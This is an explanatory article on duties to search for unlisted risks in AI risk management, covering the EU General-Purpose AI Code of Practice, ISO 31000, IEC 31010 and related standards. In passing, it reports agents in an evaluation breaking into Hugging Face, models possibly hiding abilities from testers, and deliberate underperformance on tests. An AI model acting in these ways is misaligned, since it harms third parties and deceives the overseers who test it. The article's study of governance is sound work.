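# Open-ended risk identification duties in AI risk management codes and standards

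## What it means to search for unlisted risks

Open-ended risk identification is a search for risks that is not limited to a fixed list of categories. In AI governance, it means that a developer looks for severe dangers that no law, code or company policy has yet named, as well as testing for those already listed. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, includes one such duty. Developers of the most advanced models can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. ISO 31000, the international guideline on risk management, and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, give related guidance to all kinds of organisations. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' safety policies, scores developers on whether they commit to such a search.

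The vocabulary and much of the method for this search come from engineering, where people looked for unforeseen faults in boilers, aircraft and chemical plants long before anyone looked for them in AI models.

### Hazards, risks and the order of the work

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) maintains a common vocabulary for risk management, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022) reproduces unchanged. The terms are easiest to follow with a concrete example, such as the hot-water tank in the basement of an apartment building.

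A hazard is a source of potential harm, such as the hot, pressurized water in a building's hot-water tank. "Risk source" is a wider term for anything that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination. A relief valve that has rusted shut is a risk source, and so is a maintenance contract that leaves unclear who should inspect the valve. If the tank bursts, the burst is an event and a scalded tenant is its consequence. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so a risk can be welcome. Safety engineers and the AI Act define it more narrowly, as the combination of a harm's probability and severity.

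Risk identification is the process of finding, recognising and describing risks. For example, an inspector notices the valve on a basement tank and records that the tank could burst. In risk analysis, the inspector estimates how likely a burst is and how badly it would hurt someone. In risk evaluation, the inspector compares the result with criteria the owner set beforehand and decides whether the risk is tolerable. If it is not, the owner fits a second valve or replaces the tank.

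The review *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sets out the same order for AI: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation, mitigation. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that deals with severe risks, identification is the first of four steps in a full assessment.

Identification's place in the process matters because every later step works only on the risks it finds. If an inspector overlooks a valve, there will be no estimate of its failure rate, whereas a colleague could at least dispute a poor estimate. In the ISO vocabulary, a note to the definition of residual risk, the risk that remains after treatment, says that it "can contain unidentified risk". Ziosi and colleagues point out that information from outside testers can reveal new risks during analysis and prompt another round, so a risk missed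 at first may still be found.

### What AI developers list, and why the lists are short

A general-purpose AI model learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can perform many different tasks. The same model may write software, tutor a chemistry student and carry out tasks on a computer as an agent. The most capable are called frontier models.

Frontier AI developers publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's study of twelve such documents, describes them as corporate policies that outline a company's risk management practices and justify how those practices keep risk at an acceptable level. Most frameworks are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company judges that a model would pose severe risk without new protections. The company tests the model and, if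 it has crossed a threshold, must add safeguards or hold the model back. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, a model reaches the "High" level for biology and chemistry once it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI cannot then deploy it without sufficient safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the higher "Critical" threshold for cyber attack, and announced stronger monitoring and security for the company's research.

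Frontier AI safety frameworks cover few categories of danger. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). As of December 2025, eleven covered between two and four categories, and Google DeepMind's covered five. Biological weapons and cyber attack are the most common, followed by the automation of AI research. A few companies add loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. Some of these frameworks have changed since, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had begun to revise its own, so any list of categories should be dated.

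Lists of tracked risks are short partly because they rely on thresholds. A threshold works only if a test can show which side of it a model is on, so a danger that nobody knows how to measure is hard to include. OpenAI made measurability a requirement in April 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Google DeepMind defines its thresholds as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along the main foreseeable paths. Cost is presumably another reason, since every added category commits the company to a threat model, a set of tests and possibly a delayed release.

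A company that makes commitments about three dangers it can measure has arguably promised more than one that lists thirty and can test for none. But choosing risks by whether they can be measured limits what the list can include. Ziosi and colleagues find that many company frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and pay less systematic attention to how the company deploys it, which tools it can access and how people use it, all of which are also sources of risk.

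### Three meanings of "unknown risk"

People use the phrase "unknown risk" for three different situations, and much confusion about the duty to search comes from mixing them up.

An unlisted risk can be a kind of harm that nobody has yet described. Doctors first recognised Legionnaires' disease, a pneumonia people catch by breathing in droplets of contaminated water, after an outbreak at a Philadelphia hotel in the summer of 1976. Before then, no inspector of a building's water system could have put it in a report. Nobody can name a current AI example, because naming the harm would mean that someone had already described it. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer expect frontier AI to produce some such outcomes, which they call "unexpectable".

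Searching for unlisted risks can also mean looking for new ways that a familiar harm could happen. Scalding is an old danger of hot-water tanks, but a thermostat that a stranger can turn up over the internet is a new cause of it. The breach that prompted OpenAI's revision is at least partly an example. In July 2026, agents that the company was running through a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. Cyber attack was already on OpenAI's list, but that risk is usually pictured as a malicious person getting help from a model, whereas this attack began inside the developer's own test.

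An unlisted risk is probably most often a harm that experts know well but the list omits. Any competent plumber knows about Legionnaires' disease, but a checklist that covers only pressure and burns will miss it. Collman and colleagues, writing in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards advanced AI as an extreme danger, borrow a distinction from the petroleum industry. There, a risk is "unknown" if the company did not expect it, even if someone knew of it, so an engineer's private worry counts as unknown. A risk becomes "known" when the company has documented it and management has either signed off on it or adopted a plan to reduce it.

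Some AI risk frameworks list large-scale persuasion and others do not. The EU Code names harmful manipulation as one of its four specified systemic risks, and Google DeepMind's framework also covers it. Anthropic's policy of March 2025 acknowledged the danger but left it out of the company's commitments, on the ground that nobody yet understood the capability well enough. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved persuasion to other company policies. The same announcement introduced "Research Categories" for areas that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet the tracking criteria, including nuclear and radiological risks and a model's deliberate underperformance on tests. Anthropic was tracking nuclear and radiological weapons at the time. A risk can therefore be listed at one company and unlisted at its competitor, and neither fact is strong evidence of how dangerous it is.

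A search can achieve much more in some of these cases than in others. Omissions are the easiest to find because the knowledge already exists, in published catalogues of AI risks, other companies' lists, accident records or people who work in the field concerned. Companies miss them mostly because they do not consult these sources.

New routes to a harm take more work to find, but engineers have methods for finding them. One is to reason backwards from the harm to everything that could cause it, as in a fishbone diagram, which draws the causes as bones leading to the event at the head. Another is the hazard and operability study, in which engineers go through a system part by part and consider what would happen if there were more of something, less of it, or none. Ziosi and colleagues caution that engineers designed these techniques for bounded systems with predictable behaviour. The fishbone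 method works poorly for causes that reinforce one another, such as competition between companies.

Developers can search for unlisted risks by watching for precursors, such as unexpected model behavior, abilities no one trained for, and patterns of use that fit no category, because they cannot look directly for a harm that no one has described. Doctors discovered Legionnaires' disease by investigating an unusual number of illnesses, and found the bacterium that caused it afterwards. Similarly, a developer who takes odd results seriously has some chance of noticing a new harm before it hurts anyone. It is hard to say how good that chance is, because an anomaly does not show which harm it is connected to.

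### The case for looking beyond the list

Conventional safety assessment begins with a product's intended use and then adds reasonably foreseeable misuses. An inspector can do this for a hot-water tank because everyone knows what it is for, but a general-purpose AI model has no fixed use to start from. Other companies build it into products its developer has never seen, and many harms arise only then, long after the developer's main assessment. Ziosi and colleagues add that most organisations do not systematically write out misuse scenarios.

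Stelling and colleagues stress that capabilities can improve quickly and unpredictably, possibly before adequate safeguards exist, and that an advanced model might hide a dangerous ability from its testers. This is a weaker reason to go beyond the list than it seems, because rapid progress may only carry models over thresholds that companies have already set. Astra's cyber capabilities alarmed OpenAI, for example, but the company had tracked that category for years. Rapid progress supports an open-ended search to the extent that it also brings new types of ability. A model that can operate a computer by itself for long stretches is at least a possible example.

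Their other main argument is that, while aviation and nuclear power became safer in large part by learning from accidents, an AI-enabled pandemic or a loss of control over autonomous systems might leave no opportunity to learn. Past incidents are a poor guide in any case. Ziosi and colleagues note that the public incident databases rely largely on voluntary reports, which over-represent events that attract attention, and no record can contain an unprecedented event. Similarly, under a recital on the precautionary principle in the European Commission's text, signatories should take the expected course of AI development into account when they identify risks.

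The possibility of irreversible harm is as much a reason to test thoroughly for biological weapons risks as to search for unlisted ones. The specific reasons to look beyond the list are that these models have open-ended uses and that existing lists differ. Twelve companies assessed broadly similar technology and listed different dangers. Unless the companies' models differ far more than their abilities suggest, some of those lists have gaps.

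One objection to searching for unlisted risks is that the search has no natural end, and that looking for speculative harms takes time away from better tests for the grave ones already identified. Nobody can prove that a search is complete. When a search finds nothing new, either there was nothing to find or the search was too shallow, and the report reads the same in both cases. Longer lists of risks do not solve this problem. Ziosi and colleagues relay a warning from earlier work that risk taxonomies can give a misleading sense of completeness.

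Some companies have nonetheless come close to claiming completeness. Anthropic's March 2025 policy committed the company to making a compelling case that no danger outside its evaluations carried substantial risk. Collman and colleagues point to persuasion, which the same policy set aside, as an obvious counterexample. They want developers to put a number on the total risk, including the part nobody has identified, and to revise it as they learn. That is a reasonable request for omissions and new routes, because a company can count how often it has missed them before. For harms that no one has conceived of, the number would be close to a guess, as Collman and colleagues acknowledge.

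They also compare frontier development to crossing a minefield, where one has to avoid the mines one can detect, get better at detecting them, and somehow avoid the mines one cannot detect. Searching for unlisted risks improves detection, but it does not protect against the mines that remain hidden. For those, a developer needs wide safety margins and a willingness to stop. A workable duty therefore has to apply to the search itself: who looked, where, with what methods, and what they did with each finding. A developer can breach such a duty by not looking or by discarding an awkward result. It does not breach the duty merely because a harm later appears that no reasonable search would have found.

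## What the EU Code of Practice requires

The duty behind the Code comes from Article 55 of the AI Act, which applies to providers (companies that develop general-purpose models and put them on the EU market) whose models pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reproduces the article. A provider must evaluate its model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". It must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level and their sources, report serious incidents, and give the model adequate cybersecurity. Article 55 lists no particular dangers, so what a provider has to look for depends on how the Act defines systemic risk.

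Under Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act, a risk is systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's provider to companies that build products on the model and then to their customers.

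The words "reasonably foreseeable" limit how far a company has to search. A harm that specialists already know about is foreseeable even if no AI company has listed it, and a new route to a familiar harm usually is too. A harm that nobody could have imagined is not foreseeable, so the phrase covers it only once it begins to occur. A lawyer could argue that the definition is wider, because its alternative ground, reach, does not depend on foreseeability. But a company can hardly search for an impact it has no idea of, except by following up anomalies.

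The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts set up under the Act. Such an alert can bring a model under Article 55, but classification does not by itself add any danger to a list. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter said, in a statement the Commission published with the final text, that they had written it for only about 5 to 15 providers.

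The Code is voluntary. Its objectives, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the law. A signatory that tested for the Code's named risks but ignored an obvious risk outside that list would therefore have a weak defence under Article 55, and probably under the Code too.

### Measure 2.1, step by step

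Commitment 2 of the Code is to identify the systemic risks stemming from a model, and Measure 2.1 sets out the procedure. One half of it is closed. Every signatory must treat four specified risks as identified, whatever its own search turns up:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that a model makes easier or worse;
- loss of control over a model;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks that a model enables;
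- harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs among large populations or important decision-makers.

The other half is an open-ended process with three steps. Suppose several large banks run their payments through software built on the same model, and one fault in the model could stop all those payments at once.

Signatories first compile a list of risks that "could stem from the model and be systemic", so a risk needs only to be possible to qualify. The list must build on five types of risk in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The appendix adds a dozen examples that signatories "will draw upon", including major accidents, public mental health, privacy, the environment, non-human welfare, economic security, democratic processes, concentration of power and sexual images made without consent.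 The payments failure belongs on the list as a risk to economic security and critical sectors.

In the second step, the signatory analyses the nature and sources of each candidate risk. Appendix 1.2 describes a risk's nature by repeating the three parts of the legal definition as essential characteristics and adding six contributing ones, such as growing with a model's capabilities or reach, moving faster than anyone can respond, setting off other risks, or being hard to reverse. A payments failure would be fast and would cascade. Appendix 1.3 lists 37 sources of risk, which cover a model's capabilities (such as long-horizon planning), its propensities, or tendencies (such as unreliable performance), its affordances, or the opportunities its setting gives it, and other circumstances (such as the number of business users). The payments failure would combine poor reliability with access to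 critical systems and a large number of dependent firms.

The third step is to decide, based on that analysis, which candidates are systemic risks stemming from the model. In the example, a much weaker model could cause the same failure if enough banks relied on it, so a signatory might conclude that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities and drop it. The filter in Appendix 1.2 can remove a real danger, and the outcome depends heavily on how strictly a company applies it.

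Measure 2.1 leaves the search method almost entirely to the signatory. It requires a "structured process", but the Code does not specify a minimum number of candidate risks, a technique for generating them, or who should take part. The principle of cooperation in the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation, mentions the importance of engaging experts and lay people from civil society and academia, but Measure 2.1 does not include this step.

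The Code's glossary widens the search a little by defining "including" as a word that introduces a set that is the minimum required and "indicative of further items". The definition also covers grammatical variants such as "include", which heads each group of sources in Appendix 1.3. A signatory that considers only the 37 sources does the minimum, and the Code expects it to consider whether similar items are missing. The descriptions of the specified risks use the same word. Cyber offence, for example, "includes" lowering the barriers for malicious people but is not limited to it. An attack that agents begin by themselves during a developer's test, as happened at Hugging Face, therefore arguably belongs to a listed risk. New routes to listed harms thus fall partly within the closed half of the duty, which covers the listed risks.

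The dozen examples in Appendix 1.1 have a weaker status. Signatories are to "draw upon" them, which suggests that a signatory must consider them but may leave some off its list. A company that left off all of them without explanation would struggle to show that it had drawn upon them.

The recital on the precautionary principle bears on how much evidence a candidate risk needs, especially where scientific data are too thin or too poor for a complete assessment. A signatory that followed it would not rule out the payments failure merely because nobody had measured how many banks depend on the model, and would also consider how many might depend on it in a year if adoption continued at the present rate. However, recitals only guide the reading of the measures, and this one became milder during drafting. In the second and third drafts signatories "will take" such trends into account, whereas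 in the final text the trends "should be taken into account".

### The information behind the list

A signatory cannot compile the list from imagination alone, because Measure 2.1 specifies three kinds of information that it must take into account.

The first is what the Code calls model-independent information, meaning facts and research that are not specific to one model. Measure 3.1 gives eight examples of methods for gathering it, from which a company can choose: web searches, literature reviews, market analyses, reviews of training data, incident databases, forecasts of general trends, expert interviews, and surveys or consultations with ordinary people, including vulnerable groups. A signatory worried about payment systems might ask bank supervisors how they would cope if several banks failed on the same day, or study past outages at cloud providers.

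The second kind concerns the model itself and similar models. The signatory must use what it learns from serious incidents, near misses (situations in which a serious incident could have happened but did not), and post-market monitoring, which is the observation of a model after release. The monitoring methods suggested in Measure 3.5 include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who report flaws, dialogue with affected groups, watching public forums for patterns of use, and reading the hidden reasoning that some models produce before they answer.

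Similar models matter most to a company releasing its first powerful model, since it has no record of its own. The Code's glossary defines similar models by their capabilities, propensities and affordances, as far as a signatory can judge these from public or private information, regardless of who made them. If one company's chatbot contributes to a serious incident, every signatory with a comparable model has to consider whether the same could happen with its own.

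The third kind is information that the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these providers, publishes or sends directly to signatories. The same applies to information from the scientific panel and from other initiatives that the AI Office endorses for this purpose, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links government bodies that study advanced AI. This may be the most useful part of the measure for unlisted risks. If the panel warned that a new ability had made a new kind of harm possible, each signatory would have to consider the warning, even without an amendment to the Code, but would not have to agree with it. A report from a body the AI Office had not endorsed would reach the list only if the signatory found it during its own research.

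This channel's usefulness depends on whether the authorities monitor new developments in AI. In July 2025 the chairs doubted that they did. They wrote that AI Office staff were few and under constant deadlines, so it was "nobody's job" to scan the frontier of AI development and consider what it meant for the Office's work. The chairs asked for a foresight unit staffed by people with a strong technical record.

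### Whether any clause requires testing with no risk in mind

The Code's rules on information and testing, in Commitment 3, apply after risks have been identified. Signatories must analyse "each identified systemic risk". They gather information relevant to "the systemic risk", evaluate the model for it, and monitor the released model to judge whether the risk remains acceptable. Measure 3.2 also requires open-ended testing "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties", but the stated purpose of that testing is to improve understanding of the systemic risk. It is therefore unclear whether signatories must ever examine a model without a particular risk in mind.

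On a narrow reading, the Code lets a company identify risks from documents and reports and then test the model for those risks, without exploratory testing. The staffing rules in Appendix 3 fit this reading well. Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the systemic risk in question, shown by, for example, a relevant doctorate or three years' work in a directly relevant field. Outside evaluators need significant expertise in the same risk. The appendix does not provide for a team whose job is to explore. According to the glossary, model evaluation "can be used in all stages" of risk assessment, which permits exploratory testing during identification but does not require it.

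The drafting history also favours the narrow reading. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) contained a separate provision on exploratory work, Sub-Measure 10.7. It would have required signatories to ensure "significant amounts" of this work, for example through open-ended red teaming, in which qualified outsiders probe a model for harmful behaviour without deciding beforehand which harm to look for. Signatories would also have had to look beyond the risks and capabilities already identified and "strive to identify new risks". The final Code contains no such sentence.

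The broad reading starts from Article 55 of the Act, which requires adversarial testing to identify systemic risks. Testing that starts only after identification cannot serve that purpose well. Measure 2.1 also supports this reading, because the list of risks has to take into account relevant information about the model, which companies must first gather. This includes information gathered under Measure 3.1, and the cross-reference would achieve little if companies collected such information only about risks they had already found. A recital says the whole chapter should be interpreted purposively, with a focus on assessing and mitigating systemic risks. Finally, under Measure 1.2, signatories run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points they choose, and increase the breadth or depth of the assessment depending on the results. The measure does not tie the lighter evaluations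 to a particular risk, and "breadth" would be an odd word if the range of risks could never grow.

The narrow reading is closer to the wording of Measure 3.2, and no clause plainly requires testing without a particular risk in mind. A regulator who wanted to require such testing would do better to rely on Article 55 than on the Code. In many cases, the two readings would differ only modestly in practice. The four specified risks always count as identified, so every signatory must do some open-ended testing for each of them unless an earlier assessment still holds. One of the four, loss of control, covers so many kinds of behaviour that testing for it will probably also reveal unexpected behaviour of other kinds. These findings then count as relevant information about the model, which the signatory must consider when it next lists risks.

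The difference is larger for harms that have little in common with the four specified risks. For example, a model's manner might encourage isolated users to depend on it in ways that harm their mental health. A cybersecurity specialist testing for unexpected hacking skills would have no reason to talk with the model daily for months, and so would probably miss this. Interviews with users might reveal the problem, but Measure 3.1 lists them only as one method a signatory may choose.

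### How an unlisted risk fares after identification

Once a signatory has identified an unlisted risk under Measure 2.1, most of the Code applies to it in full. The company must develop scenarios of how the harm could happen, evaluate the model, estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and keep monitoring after release. It must generally bring in independent external evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than an earlier model that was accepted or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. Appendix 3 suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A risk dropped at the third step of Measure 2.1 requires almost no further work.

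When a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable, the Code sets lighter requirements for risks it does not specify. For the specified risks, Measure 4.1 requires measurable risk tiers defined at least partly by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For any other risk, a signatory that finds tiers unsuitable may define "other appropriate" criteria. In the payments example, a company might call the risk acceptable as long as each bank can switch to a different system within an hour.

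Dropping the tiers also affects other duties. For each risk with tiers, the signatory must estimate in its safety framework when one of its models will exceed the highest tier reached so far, and must describe the safeguards each tier would require. For a risk judged by other criteria, the signatory does not have to make this estimate or, going by the Code's wording, describe safeguards in this way.

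This exception dates from the third draft. The second draft had required tiers for every identified risk, with a target of 100 per cent. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that tiers became optional for other risks, where they might not be appropriate, in response to stakeholder feedback. The change probably helps risk identification more than it harms it, because requiring a measurable threshold for every identified risk would have given companies another reason to leave hard-to-measure dangers off their lists. However, it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the criteria for an unlisted risk are strict or lenient.

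Measure 4.1 requires the signatory to judge whether the "overall systemic risk" is acceptable, as well as each identified risk, and to apply a safety margin that allows for uncertainty in its assessments. One example the measure gives of such uncertainty is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", so a company whose earlier searches missed risks that later came to light should arguably leave a wider margin. The Code does not define overall systemic risk. A signatory could take it to include risks the search has missed, but could equally take it to mean only the identified risks added together.

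### When the signatory has to search again

Under Measure 1.2, a signatory must complete a full assessment, including risk identification, at least before it places a model on the market. It need not repeat any part of an earlier assessment that still holds. This is sensible for small updates, but it also allows a company to reuse an old list of risks for a new model if it judges that the list remains appropriate.

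Some other exemptions in the Code still require a company to search for risks. For example, a signatory can skip external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, but it must first carry out systemic risk identification and find no materially different scenario that it can reasonably foresee. The reference model itself may have come onto the market before July 2025, in which case nobody searched it for risks under these rules.

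Under Measures 1.2 and 7.6, one of two triggers for another full assessment after release is evidence that materially undermines the signatory's case for considering the risks acceptable. The Code's examples include changed capabilities, new uses or integrations, serious incidents or near misses with the model or a similar one, and anything else that suggests the assessment is materially inaccurate. Credible evidence of an overlooked risk would surely qualify. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the signatory must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version.

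The other trigger is time. At least every six months, a signatory must send the AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models, based on a fresh full assessment. No update is required if the model has not changed since the last report, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer for each identified risk. An unchanged model can still become dangerous as people find new uses for it, and the signatory then has to rely on its monitoring to notice.

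Measure 1.3 requires signatories to review their safety framework at least every 12 months after a release, and sooner if there is reason to doubt it. They must assess whether its procedures suit their models as they expect to develop and use them over the next year. This review is a natural time to check whether the identification process has been missing risks. If a company finds a risk unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to add safeguards or restrict the model, then repeat risk identification. The repeat is useful because a safeguard can create new problems.

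### How the wording changed

The Code became firmer on additional risks with each draft. The chairs presented the first draft on 14 November 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025). It named six systemic risks, two more than the final text, with separate entries for large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research. Signatories "may identify further systemic risks" beyond these six. Looking for others was therefore optional except in testing, where the provision on exploratory work required it.

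The second draft, published five weeks later, named five risks and moved the automation of AI research into one called loss of human oversight. Signatories now committed to using criteria, such as whether a harm would be irreversible or could cascade, as the basis for including additional risks. But the European Commission's text was inconsistent about its examples of further risks. In one section signatories committed to considering them, and in another they were only "invited" to draw from them. In a note on the same pages, the AI Office suggested that the list of risks might eventually belong in its own guidelines, because systemic risk has to mean the same thing for all providers, whether or not they sign the Code.

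The third draft, of March 2025, committed signatories to "selecting" systemic risks significant enough to warrant further assessment. The draft added that if it "can be reasonably foreseen" that a model will pose other systemic risks, signatories "shall additionally select" them, provided that they are specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. This was the first binding wording, but it covered only foreseeable risks, and the measure contained no procedure for foreseeing them. Proving a breach would have required showing that a reasonable company would have foreseen the risk.

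The final text of July 2025 removed the condition from the measure and replaced it with the three-step process. Foreseeability still matters because it is part of the legal definition, but a signatory now breaches Measure 2.1 if it fails to compile and analyse a list, even if no further risk exists. This failure is much easier to detect. The final chapter's ten recitals also omit a statement that the European Commission had included in the preamble to the third draft, which said that gaps in the Code do not absolve providers of their responsibility to assess and mitigate systemic risks. However, the statement that adherence is not conclusive evidence has much the same effect.

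It is hard to tell who asked for these changes. The chairs received 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second, and their explanatory notes refer to "stakeholders" without naming any. In the third draft, the chairs wrote that stakeholders had wanted the scope and process of identification clarified, and that the chairs had tried to give guidance while keeping the process "practical and feasible". That phrase suggests, but does not prove, that companies pressed to limit the duty.

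BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, also responded to the third draft, in *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025), as did the Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research body. Its director, Gaia Marcus, argued that the Code should properly reflect the interests of the people who use AI products or are subject to them. Neither the chairs nor the Commission has published an account of which comments led to the stronger wording in July.

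Since then the AI Office does not appear to have issued guidance specific to Commitment 2. The chairs had asked for continuing guidance on how to comply as new developments arise, and for regular reviews of the chapter, for example every two years. The closest follow-up is the work of the Signatory Taskforce, in which the Commission discusses the Code with the companies that signed it. *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, describes the taskforce's third meeting. Participants discussed how to forecast when models might reach more dangerous capability levels, including by combining companies' estimates, and how to identify scenarios of harmful manipulation. Manipulation is already one of the four specified risks, and the Code requires forecasts only for risks that have tiers, so both topics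 mainly concern the closed half of the duty.

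## What ISO and NIST standards ask for

The Code lets each signatory choose how to search for risks, so a company that wants an existing process to follow would probably turn to the general risk management standards, which organisations in many industries already use. These standards give more practical advice on searching than the Code does, but most of them are guidance, which an outsider cannot use to show that a company has searched badly.

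### ISO 31000 and its eleven prompts

ISO 31000, in its current edition of 2018, is a guideline for managing any type of risk in any organisation. It covers risk identification in about half a page. The organisation can use whatever techniques it likes, but it should consider eleven factors and how they relate to one another. Most of the eleven are what one would expect, such as causes, consequences, vulnerabilities and the value of assets. Four of them help with unlisted risks:

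- "Indicators of emerging risks" are early signs, such as a growing number of users who talk to a chatbot for hours every night.
- "Changes in the external and internal context" would include customers connecting a harmless chatbot to their email accounts.
- "Limitations of knowledge and reliability of information" would lead a team to note that it had tested a model only in English.
- "Biases, assumptions and beliefs of those involved" would lead the same team to ask whether a room full of security engineers will think of anything except security.

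The clause also recommends that organisations identify risks whether or not they control the sources. This suits AI developers, since other companies decide how to use their models. Under the standard's principles, risk management should draw on historical and current information as well as expectations about the future, and explicitly allow for the uncertainty in both.

The standard does not explain how to do any of this. A company could discuss its biases for five minutes and truthfully report that it had considered them. ISO has published a longer specification on emerging risks, ISO/TS 31050, which has a clause on identifying them and an annex with examples of changes in context that can create them.

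An auditor cannot certify a company against ISO 31000 because it contains no requirements. ISO standards express requirements with the word "shall", and an auditor looks for evidence that the company meets each one. ISO 31000, subtitled "Guidelines", uses "should" instead. Training firms sell ISO 31000 certificates, but these go to individuals who have passed a course and are not evidence of how their employers manage risk.

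ISO 31000 is deliberately flexible because it has to suit a hospital as well as a shipping company. As a result, a developer's claim to follow it is weak evidence of how thoroughly the developer looked for unlisted risks.

### IEC 31010, the catalogue of techniques

The only entry in the bibliography of ISO 31000 is IEC 31010, an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard that describes techniques for assessing risk. The current edition, from 2019, includes the fishbone diagram, the hazard and operability study, and ways of questioning experts, such as the Delphi method. Ziosi and colleagues describe several other techniques that an AI developer could use.

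In the structured what-if technique, a facilitator leads a group through "what if" questions with the help of prompt words such as "timing" and "amount". For a group studying the banks from the previous section, whose payments all depend on one AI model, "timing" might prompt the question "What if the model answers late?" and "amount" might prompt "What if it answers twice?" By working through the second question, the group could discover that the software would pay the same invoice twice.

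Failure mode and effects analysis starts from a list of the system's parts. For each part, engineers record how it could fail, why, what would follow, and which safeguard would catch the failure. In scenario analysis, a team extends present trends over the short term and imagines credible futures for the longer term.

Some of these techniques are more open-ended than others. Failure mode analysis finds only harms that begin when something breaks, so it is likely to miss harms that a system causes while working as designed. For example, a model that writes a persuasive fraudulent letter has not failed in the engineering sense. The what-if technique and scenario analysis do not have this limitation, but their results depend heavily on who takes part.

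IEC 31010 lets organisations choose their techniques, so a company could use only the narrowest ones. Ziosi and colleagues also describe an adaptation for AI by Wisakanto and others, which starts from aspects of the system, such as its capabilities, domain knowledge and affordances, instead of physical parts. Analysts then trace how each aspect could lead to harm. This should catch the fraudulent letter, because writing persuasively is a capability, but only if somebody thought to include that capability among the aspects.

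### Two meanings of risk

ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Because it covers "risk faced by organizations", those objectives are the organisation's own. Safety standards follow ISO/IEC Guide 51 and define risk more narrowly, as the probability and severity of harm. The two definitions can produce different lists of risks.

Suppose a company sells a tool that clones a person's voice from a short recording. The company's objectives for the year are to increase revenue, keep the service online and avoid legal trouble. Fraudsters use the tool to phone elderly people in a grandchild's voice and urgently ask for money. They make 200,000 calls a year, one call in a thousand succeeds, and the average victim loses €4,000. The expected harm is 200 × €4,000, or €800,000 a year.

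None of the victims is a customer. The company's lawyers think there is a 2 per cent chance each year that a court will order it to pay €1 million, so the expected cost to the company is €20,000 a year, a fortieth of the harm. The fraud is a serious risk under the safety definition, but under the ISO 31000 definition it might appear on the company's list as a small legal risk, or not at all if nobody expects a lawsuit.

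Whether a company following ISO 31000 puts the victims on its list depends on the objectives it has chosen. The standard does not restrict what those objectives may be, so a company that adopted the objective that nobody should use its tool for fraud would list the calls. The standard also recommends consulting stakeholders, who include anyone a decision can affect, and taking account of obligations and voluntary commitments. Even so, a company with narrow objectives could work through all eleven prompts and still leave the victims out.

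The safety definition also has weaknesses. It works best where engineers can estimate how often things go wrong. Ziosi and colleagues cite the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Nobody can calculate such a figure for a harm that has never happened, and a team that insisted on one might drop the risk. But the team does not need a figure to identify a risk. It only has to ask whether someone could be hurt, and it can consider probability and severity in the analysis that follows. Harms to fundamental rights are also hard to score for severity, and researchers disagree about whether this can be done at all.

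Ziosi and colleagues take the order of the steps from ISO 31000 and rely mainly on Guide 51 for the content. That combination seems right for a frontier developer, because most of the people its models could harm will never have dealt with the company.

### The standards written for AI

ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, is also guidance and applies ISO 31000 to AI. It recommends identifying possible events through market data, incident reports on similar systems, usability studies, and interviews with experts inside and outside the company. Its list of stakeholders includes affected communities and society at large.

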